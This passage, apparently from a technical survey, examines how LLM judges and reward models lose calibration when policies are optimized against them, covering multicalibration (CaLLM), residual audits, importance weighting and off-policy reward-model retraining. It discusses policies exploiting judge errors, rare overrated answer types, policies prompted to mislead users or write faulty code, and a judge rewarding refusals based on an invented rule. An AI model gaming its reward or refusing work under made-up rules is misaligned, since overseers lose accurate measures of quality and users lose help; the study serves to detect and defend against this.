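The connection to optimization takes one line. Let w(x, y) = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) be the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the new policy π is than the old one to write an answer. If the prompts stay the same and the new policy writes only answers that were possible before, then

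average error under π = E₀[w(x, y) × e(x, y)]

So if w is in C, the average error under the new policy is at most α. This bound doesn't require labels from that policy or knowing in advance which policy it will be.

In the example with equal numbers of long and short answers, a policy that writes only long answers has w = 2 for long answers and w = 0 for short ones. If the score meets the condition for long and short answers separately, the average error is at most 2α for this policy and for any other that changes only the proportions of long and short answers.

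In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem of this kind for surveys. The standard method reweights labelled data from one population to resemble another, which requires a new model for each target. They showed that a single multiaccurate predictor does nearly as well for every target. Its error exceeds that of the standard method by at most α plus a term for how far the true density ratio is from the nearest ratio in the class.

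They tested this by predicting deaths within 15 years from one US health survey and applying the predictions to another. Mortality was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second, so using the first survey's average to estimate the second's would be wrong by 10.1 points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest to 1.1, and a forest adjusted for multiaccuracy to 0.5. The adjustment also improved the forest's estimates for 11 of 12 demographic groups. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

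A second experiment is closer to optimization. Kim and colleagues made the difference between two voter surveys increasingly extreme by raising the density ratio to higher powers. Raising λ does the same to a tilted policy's density ratio, apart from rescaling. Predictors adjusted with linear functions stayed fairly accurate. Those adjusted with decision trees did well when a decision tree had also generated the shift but had considerable errors when a logistic model had, so the guarantee depended on choosing the right class of functions.

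### Which policies the class has to cover

For best-of-n and exact tilting, the density ratio depends only on the prompt and the score, so the class must contain functions of both. Calibration over all prompts failed under best-of-8 in the earlier example, and checking calibration at each score separately for easy and hard prompts would have exposed the error.

The relevant score is the corrected one, because the policy will optimize it. Each correction changes the ranking, and therefore the density ratios that matter. Multicalibration partly addresses this problem by testing for errors within bands of the corrected score.

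Reinforcement learning is harder to cover because a neural network can raise an answer's probability based on almost any feature of the text. No class small enough to check with a few thousand labels is sure to contain the resulting ratio.

Kim and colleagues also assume that the relation between features and outcome is the same in both populations. If the features are the full text of the prompt and answer, this assumption is safe, since the quality of a text doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. If the features are only a summary, such as length and topic, the policy can write worse answers with the same features. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this a transport failure and notes that it can happen even when the prompts are identical.

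### CaLLM: multicalibration for AI judges

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* applies multicalibration to judges that compare two answers. The judge outputs its confidence that the first answer is better. A language model turns each answer into a numerical representation, and CaLLM compresses the difference between the two representations to between 4 and 32 numbers. An existing multicalibration algorithm, MCGrad, then uses these numbers and the judge's confidence to search for groups of comparisons in which that confidence doesn't match human preferences. It corrects the confidence in those groups and doesn't need the biases to be specified in advance.

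The paper's main theorem limits the bias that remains in any group g. Within one band of confidence, it is at most

[α × τ + P(band) × (λφ + ψχ)] / P(g and band)

The first term is the calibration error the algorithm allows, and τ measures sampling noise. In the second term, λ is the part of the judge's error that the features can't reveal, and φ is the part of group membership they can't reveal. The third term multiplies χ, an upper bound on the error that the features can still reveal after correction, by ψ, which measures how poorly the algorithm's functions match the group.

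Because the last two terms are products, a correction can work even if the features don't identify the group. This happened with position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. On one dataset, the features predicted the position group no better than chance, yet CaLLM reduced the error from 12.3 to 2.8 percent.

Naming a bias means adding group membership to the features, for instance by recording which answer is longer. Then φ and ψ are zero, and only the first term remains.

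The table shows the results for length, with Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The measure is the largest accumulated gap, in percent, between the judge's confidence and human preferences in any length group. Dubois and colleagues designed the length regression for AlpacaEval.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Uncorrected | Length regression | CaLLM | CaLLM, biases named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 22.5 | 21.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
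| Arena | 53,800 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 14.6 | 13.5 | 12.3 |

CaLLM helped most on the datasets with the most labels and barely at all on the smallest. Naming the biases roughly halved the remaining length error on the three largest datasets. In 1,000 groups formed automatically from the texts, CaLLM also reduced errors by a median of 52 percent across the datasets.

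The comparison with the length regression overstates CaLLM's advantage, because the measure also counts general overconfidence. On Arena, the uncorrected error is about 16 percent whether one groups the comparisons by length, position or model family, so much of it probably has nothing to do with length. A fairer comparison is with methods that also learn from human labels. In all 14 combinations of dataset and bias, CaLLM had a lower error than two methods that make a single adjustment for all comparisons. For length, its error was at least 27 percent below that of the best alternative calibration method.

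Correcting the confidence also changed some verdicts, which raised the judge's agreement with people by 4.6 percentage points on average. The paper proves that accuracy must rise if the corrected judge is confident enough in its new verdicts to outweigh the remaining calibration error. But part of the gain probably comes from the extra information in the features, which lets the correction learn human preferences directly from the texts. In that sense CaLLM is partly a new judge trained on human labels, and a policy might learn to exploit its errors too.

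The paper doesn't test this. It evaluates CaLLM by cross-validation, in which the test comparisons come from the same dataset as the labels, and it doesn't select or train a policy on the corrected scores.

There is some evidence that calibration can survive training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a calibrated judge as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B and checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a second judge built on the same model, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, these runs were short, and in the experiments with added biases, some policies began to exploit the judge only after more than 400 steps.

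### The rare-group problem

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and overrates one type of answer by 0.5. If the starting policy writes this type once in 1,000 answers, the type adds only 0.0005 to the average bias. A random sample of 2,000 labelled answers contains two of them on average, and has a 14 percent chance of containing none. A policy that writes only this type, with the same relative probabilities within the type, is just log 1,000 = 6.9 nats from the starting policy, but the judge overrates everything it writes by 0.5.

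The methods described above can't reliably find such a type in 2,000 labels. Splitting the labels leaves about one example in each half. One example raises the average error of a sorted group of 200 answers by only 0.0025, far below the standard error of 0.035. An honest forest would have to find the right split from one example and estimate the bias from another.

CaLLM's guarantee weakens for the same reason, because its bound divides by the group's frequency. For a named group of frequency p whose scores all fall in one band near 0.5, the noise term τ is about 0.5 × √p, so the bound becomes

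remaining bias ≤ 0.5 × α / √p

The number of labels limits how small the tolerance α can be. With n labels, chance alone produces apparent violations of about 1/√n, or 0.022 for 2,000 labels. The table uses 0.022, which is optimistic because an algorithm that checks many groups needs a larger tolerance.

| Frequency of the type | Nats to write only this type | Added to average bias if overrated by 0.5 | Expected number in 2,000 labels | Bound on remaining bias |
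|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 0.05 | 200 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 0.005 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0005 | 2 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 1.12 |

For a type that makes up one answer in 1,000, the bound is 0.35, which equals the standard error of an average over two labels. For the rarest type, the bound is larger than the largest possible error on this scale, so it provides no guarantee.

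A judge can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be badly wrong in a group that nobody has identified. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proves this with a judge that gives every comparison a confidence of 0.5 that the first answer is better. People prefer the first answer half the time overall, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. But in a group that makes up one comparison in 1,000, people always prefer the same side, and the judge is wrong by 0.5. A correction can't remove this error if the features it uses don't distinguish the group from the other comparisons.

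Naming a rare type can reduce the number of labels needed to measure its bias, a benefit the theorem doesn't include. If a keyword identifies the type, a developer can search a large set of unlabelled answers for it and label 100 of the matches, which would measure the bias with a standard error of about 0.05. Finding 100 examples by random labelling would take about 100,000 labels. The keyword search works only for types that someone has thought of.

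How much a rare type matters depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before. Even if answers of this type always won, best-of-16 would raise their share from 0.1 percent to only 1.6 percent, adding about 0.008 to the average error. Best-of-1,000 could raise their share to 63 percent and add 0.32.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a KL penalty may not provide one. Suppose all answers score the same except the overrated type, which scores 0.5 higher. The best policy under the penalty then writes the overrated type 13 percent of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.6 percent of the time with β = 0.04.

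These are worst cases. If the overrated answers are worthless, they score only 0.5, and a policy whose other answers score 0.8 would lose reward by writing them. The policy must also produce such answers often enough during training for them to be reinforced. But if it does move to them, they are no longer rare, and a few dozen labels on its new answers would reveal an error that 2,000 labels on the old ones could easily miss.

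## Measuring the bias again on the optimized policy

A correction that holds for every policy needs labels on answers that the starting policy almost never produces. A developer can instead correct the judge only for the answers the current policy produces, and measure the bias again when the policy changes.

One way to measure the bias on the optimized policy is to reweight the old labels so that answers the new policy is likely to write count for more, which requires no new answers or labels. The most direct way is to label a sample of the new policy's answers and fit the correction again. An audit is a compromise that uses a few new labels only to check whether the old correction still holds.

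### Auditing an old correction

*Causal Judge Evaluation* uses labelled answers from one policy to predict true quality from the judge's score and the answer's length. It fits a smooth curve to the score and length, ranks the answers by the curve's predictions, and fits a step function that never falls as the rank rises. The resulting score f has the same mean as true quality on the labelled answers. Because the curve includes length, a long and a short answer with the same judge score can get different corrected scores.

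For a new policy, the error in its estimated average quality is

mean of r − mean of f = mean of (r − f)

where all the averages are over the new policy's answers. The difference r − f is the residual, which is negative when the corrected score overrates an answer. The developer labels 50 to 200 of the new policy's answers and tests whether the mean residual differs from zero. If the test finds no difference, the old correction stays in use. Otherwise the developer fits a new one or stops reporting the policy's absolute quality.

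The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. The base policy, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the labels for the correction. The others were a clone with a different random seed, the same model with modified instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the base model instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, stood in for true quality.

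Averaged over many sample sizes, the correction put 94.4 percent of policy pairs in the right order when it included length and 91.8 percent when it did not, compared with 90.9 percent for the raw scores. But including length slightly raised the typical error of the quality estimates, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three of the four new policies passed the audit, including the much larger model. The unhelpful policy failed, with a mean residual of −0.31, so its corrected score was too high by almost a third of the scale. In a smaller experiment on Python programs, with unit tests as the measure of truth, a policy that wrote deliberately faulty code had a similar residual of −0.28. There, 31 percent of the answers scored below the tenth percentile of the base policy's scores, a range with few labels. Below the lowest labelled score, the step function is flat, so terrible answers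 get the same corrected score as bad ones.

These policies were instructed to perform badly, not trained to raise the judge's score. Their answers tended to score low, whereas an optimized policy's answers cluster at the top of the scale, where the correction may fail differently. The experiment shows that the audit can catch a large shift in bias, but it doesn't test the kind of shift that optimization causes. The programming experiment also showed a smaller shift from a more ordinary cause. When GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, the mean residual was −0.065.

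Small shifts are harder to detect. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the developer labels 100 answers. The mean residual then has a standard error of 0.02, and a test at the 5 percent level would miss a true shift of 0.03 about two times in three. So passing the audit means only that the shift is probably not large.

The mean residual can also be zero because errors cancel. If the corrected score overrates a policy's long answers by 0.2 and underrates an equal number of short ones by 0.2, the policy passes the test. Further training against that score would still favour the long answers, because the next change in average error depends on the covariance between error and score, not on the current average. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests testing the residuals separately in ten bands. With 200 labels and the same standard deviation, each band would have a standard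 error of 0.045, and errors on long and short answers could still cancel within a band.

### Why reweighting old answers failed

A developer may be able to estimate the average error under a new policy without new labels by using the earlier formula, E₀[w × e]. The developer multiplies each old answer's error by its density ratio w and takes the average, a technique called importance weighting. The same technique can estimate a policy's average quality.

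If a few answers have enormous weights, the average depends almost entirely on them. The effective sample size measures this problem:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals the number of answers if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single answer carries all the weight.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* used importance weighting to estimate the quality of each new policy from the base policy's answers. The table gives the effective sample size as a percentage of the 4,961 answers. Coverage is the share of the base policy's answers that are typical of the new policy. An answer counts as typical if its probability per token under the new policy reaches a threshold that 90 percent of the new policy's own answers meet.

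| New policy | Effective sample size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the base policy | 26.2% | 79.6% |
| Modified instructions | 0.6% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 25.6% |

For the three policies that really differed from the base policy, almost 5,000 answers gave an effective sample size of only 20 to 35. The study then smoothed the weights by basing them on the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size to at least 82 percent of the number of answers, but the estimates still put only 47 percent of policy pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing. Nearly equal weights mostly reproduce the base policy's average, regardless of the new policy.

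The study could not separate the two causes. One was poor overlap, since the base policy rarely wrote the kinds of answers the new policies tended to write. The other was unreliable probabilities, because the clone's effective sample size was below 100 percent even though it was the same model with the same instructions.

Exact probabilities wouldn't have solved the problem, because poor overlap is enough to make importance weighting fail. In a simulation with exact weights and moderately different policies, coverage fell from over 80 percent for answers of 25 tokens to under 1 percent for answers of 400. A short calculation gives a general limit. With n labels, the effective sample size is about n / E₀[w²]. The average of w² under the old policy equals the average of w under the new one, which is at least exp(average of log w), or exp(KL). So

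effective number of labels ≤ n × exp(−KL)

By this limit, 2,000 labels are worth at most 271 when the new policy is 2 nats away, 37 at 4 nats and 2 at 6.9 nats. The last figure equals the average number of examples those labels contain of a type that makes up one answer in 1,000. Reweighting is therefore reasonable for mild selection such as best-of-16, where 2,000 labels are still worth about 240, but useless for a policy that training has moved by tens of nats.

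### Reweighting old labels to retrain a reward model

Yet Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that reweighting old labels produced better policies. They observed that a reward model is usually too simple to represent true quality exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the starting policy's answers. That approximation may be poor for another policy's answers.

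Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. Fitted to answers of 50 to 200 words, the line slopes upward. A policy optimized against this model will soon write 500-word answers, for which the best-fitting line slopes downward. More labels on short answers make the estimated slope more precise, but even unlimited labels wouldn't bring it to the right value for long answers. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent.

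The proposed remedy works in rounds:

1. Train the policy against the current reward model for 100,000 answers.
2. For each labelled pair of answers a and b, compute the weight w = [π(a) π(b)] / [π₀(a) π₀(b)], where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one.
3. Retrain the reward model on the old pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
4. Resume training the policy, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy instead of the starting one.

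If the weights are exact, the retrained reward model approaches the best approximation for the current policy as the number of labels grows. But the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove is proportional to the largest weight, so it guarantees little when some weights are very large.

The method did well in their experiments. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold judge, which labelled the training pairs and scored the final policies. The table shows how often this judge preferred a policy's answers to reference answers.

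| Task | Policy | Standard training | Three rounds with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries | Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Short chat | Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several training runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold judge in a further test on summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

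The reweighting probably did not cause most of this gain. To keep the weights from varying too much, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which makes them almost equal. A pair that has become 10⁴³ times less likely under the new policy still has a weight of about 0.9. In a separate run on summaries, standard training gave a win rate of 59.6 percent and the full method gave 71.7 percent. Resetting the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, which is about two thirds of the full method's gain.

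The remaining 4 points come from a single run, and the comparison includes no reward model retrained with equal weights. A model retrained on the same data may make different mistakes from its predecessor, so switching models might help by itself. Larger weights, with powers up to 0.03, did no better.

The clearest support for the theory comes from a toy problem in which each "answer" was a point on a plane and the reward model was a tiny network. The weights could be used at full size. Retraining made the reward model accurate again near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stalled.

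The language experiments and the failed estimates in *Causal Judge Evaluation* use weights for different purposes. An estimate of a policy's average quality gets all its information about that policy from the weights, so making them nearly equal removes that information. A reward model retrained with nearly equal weights is still about as good as the original, and it scores the policy's new answers directly. Ackermann and colleagues also used a different criterion for success. They asked whether the policy improved, which it can do even if the judge's bias on its answers remains unknown. Neither study found a way to measure a distant policy's bias from old labels.

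### A correction that held during training

A correction fitted before training sometimes keeps working without adjustment. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a 27-billion-parameter judge estimated the probability that an answer to a math problem was correct, without seeing an answer key. The researchers asked about each answer twice, swapping the order of the options "correct" and "incorrect", and averaged the results to cancel position bias. They fitted two calibration parameters on 1,024 answers from four other models, then left the judge unchanged while they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems from MATH.

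Training lasted 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers to each problem. Over these 25,600 answers, the judge's calibration error was 0.074. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout training, so the gap didn't grow, whereas it grows in overoptimization. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, about the same as when the answer key provided the reward (76.9 percent). Training with random rewards gave only 72.8 percent.

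Most of the calibration error was also fairly harmless. A calibration error can't be smaller than the average gap, so at least 0.04 of the 0.074 reflects scores that were too low overall. To the extent that the judge underrated all answers to a problem equally, the error didn't affect the advantages.

This is good evidence that optimization doesn't have to undo a judge's calibration, but it comes from one run in one subject. The judge was about 16 times as large as the policy, which may have made its mistakes hard for the policy to find. The run was also too short to rule out slower exploitation.

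The same judge did worse on harder problems. In another run, the policy trained for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that it had initially solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave the policy's answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The policy doesn't seem to have caused this gap by exploiting the judge, because the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9 to 10 percent.

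A change in the share of correct answers probably explains much of the difference. In the calibration data, 36 percent of answers were correct. The policy was probably right more than half the time on the full set of problems, where the judge's probabilities were too low, and it was right much less often on the hard set, where they were too high. As explained earlier, calibration fails in these directions when the share of correct answers changes.

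*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this effect directly on human preferences between pairs of answers. People preferred the first answer in 51 percent of the test pairs. Calibration gave estimates 0.14 too low when it was fitted to labels in which the first answer won 30 percent of the time, and 0.14 too high when that share was 70 percent. The sensitivity-specificity formula had an average bias below 0.007 in every case, but when the share in the labels matched the share in the test pairs, its typical error was 0.032, compared with 0.009 for calibration.

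Refitting to the new answers can reduce such errors with few labels. When the judge from *Calibrated Decision Rewards* scored programs instead of mathematics, refitting on 100 labelled programs cut its calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* proposes the same remedy for hard mathematics problems but does not test it. Zhuang and colleagues also successfully recalibrated on best-of-n winners, though this too involved no training.

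### The limits of repeated correction

None of these three studies collected new labels during training and refitted the judge to them, so the case for doing this repeatedly rests on indirect evidence. Collecting labels is a bigger obstacle than computing. Auditing a 500-step run every 10 steps with 100 labels each time would require 5,000 labels, and fitting a separate correction for each kind of answer would require many more. By comparison, each retraining of a 1-billion-parameter reward model in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments took about 52 minutes, including the time to compute the weights, while each round of policy training took 169 minutes.

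*Causal Judge Evaluation* derives a rule for dividing a budget between judge scores and labels when estimating a policy's average quality:

labels per judge score = √(cost of a score / cost of a label) × √(V_label / V_score)

V_label and V_score measure the uncertainty from having few labels and few scored answers, respectively. In the main experiment, the second square root was about 0.67. With labels about 16 times as expensive as scores, the best plan was to label 17 percent of the answers. If a label cost 1,000 times as much as a score, the share would be about 2 percent. The rule minimizes the error in the average, so it doesn't ensure enough labels to find a rare type of answer.

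The policy also keeps changing after each measurement. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, most of the rewarded features spread within 100 steps once the policy began to exploit them, so an audit every 200 steps could come after most of the damage. But Ackermann and colleagues got worse results when they corrected more often, retraining the reward model after 50,000 or 25,000 answers instead of 100,000. They suspect that the second network their algorithm uses to predict scores needed time to adapt to each new reward model. GRPO has no such network and might work with more frequent changes. Each additional round also raised the win rate by less, from 68.6 percent after two rounds to 71.7, 74.4 and 74.9 percent after three, four and five.

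New labels alone may not be enough to improve the policy. In the example with long and short answers, once the policy writes only long ones, the average bias in the new sample is one point, but subtracting it from every score doesn't change what the policy writes. To do that, the correction must lower the scores of long answers relative to short ones, which appear only in the old sample. This is a reason to keep the old labels and fit the correction to both sets.

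Even then, correcting one error can move the policy to another, as when a length penalty led a policy to express more confidence. Each round of labels removes errors only after the policy has found them. Using a verifier on some training steps avoids this delay, provided the verifier is correct. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, this method recovered much of the lost accuracy for some triggers.

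Labels can also share the judge's errors. If g is the labeller's score, an audit measures the mean of g − f, which equals the mean of r − f only if the labeller is right on average. In the main experiment of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the judge and the labeller were both OpenAI models with identical instructions, so any preference they shared would not appear in the residuals. The study treats choosing a trustworthy labeller as a separate problem. This problem can be serious, as it was with the gold judge that gave full marks to refusals based on an invented rule.

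*Calibrated Decision Rewards* avoided the problem by checking answers against a key, but a developer who has a key for every question can train on it directly. For open-ended tasks, independent labels usually have to come from people, who are expensive and can also be misled by a confident answer.
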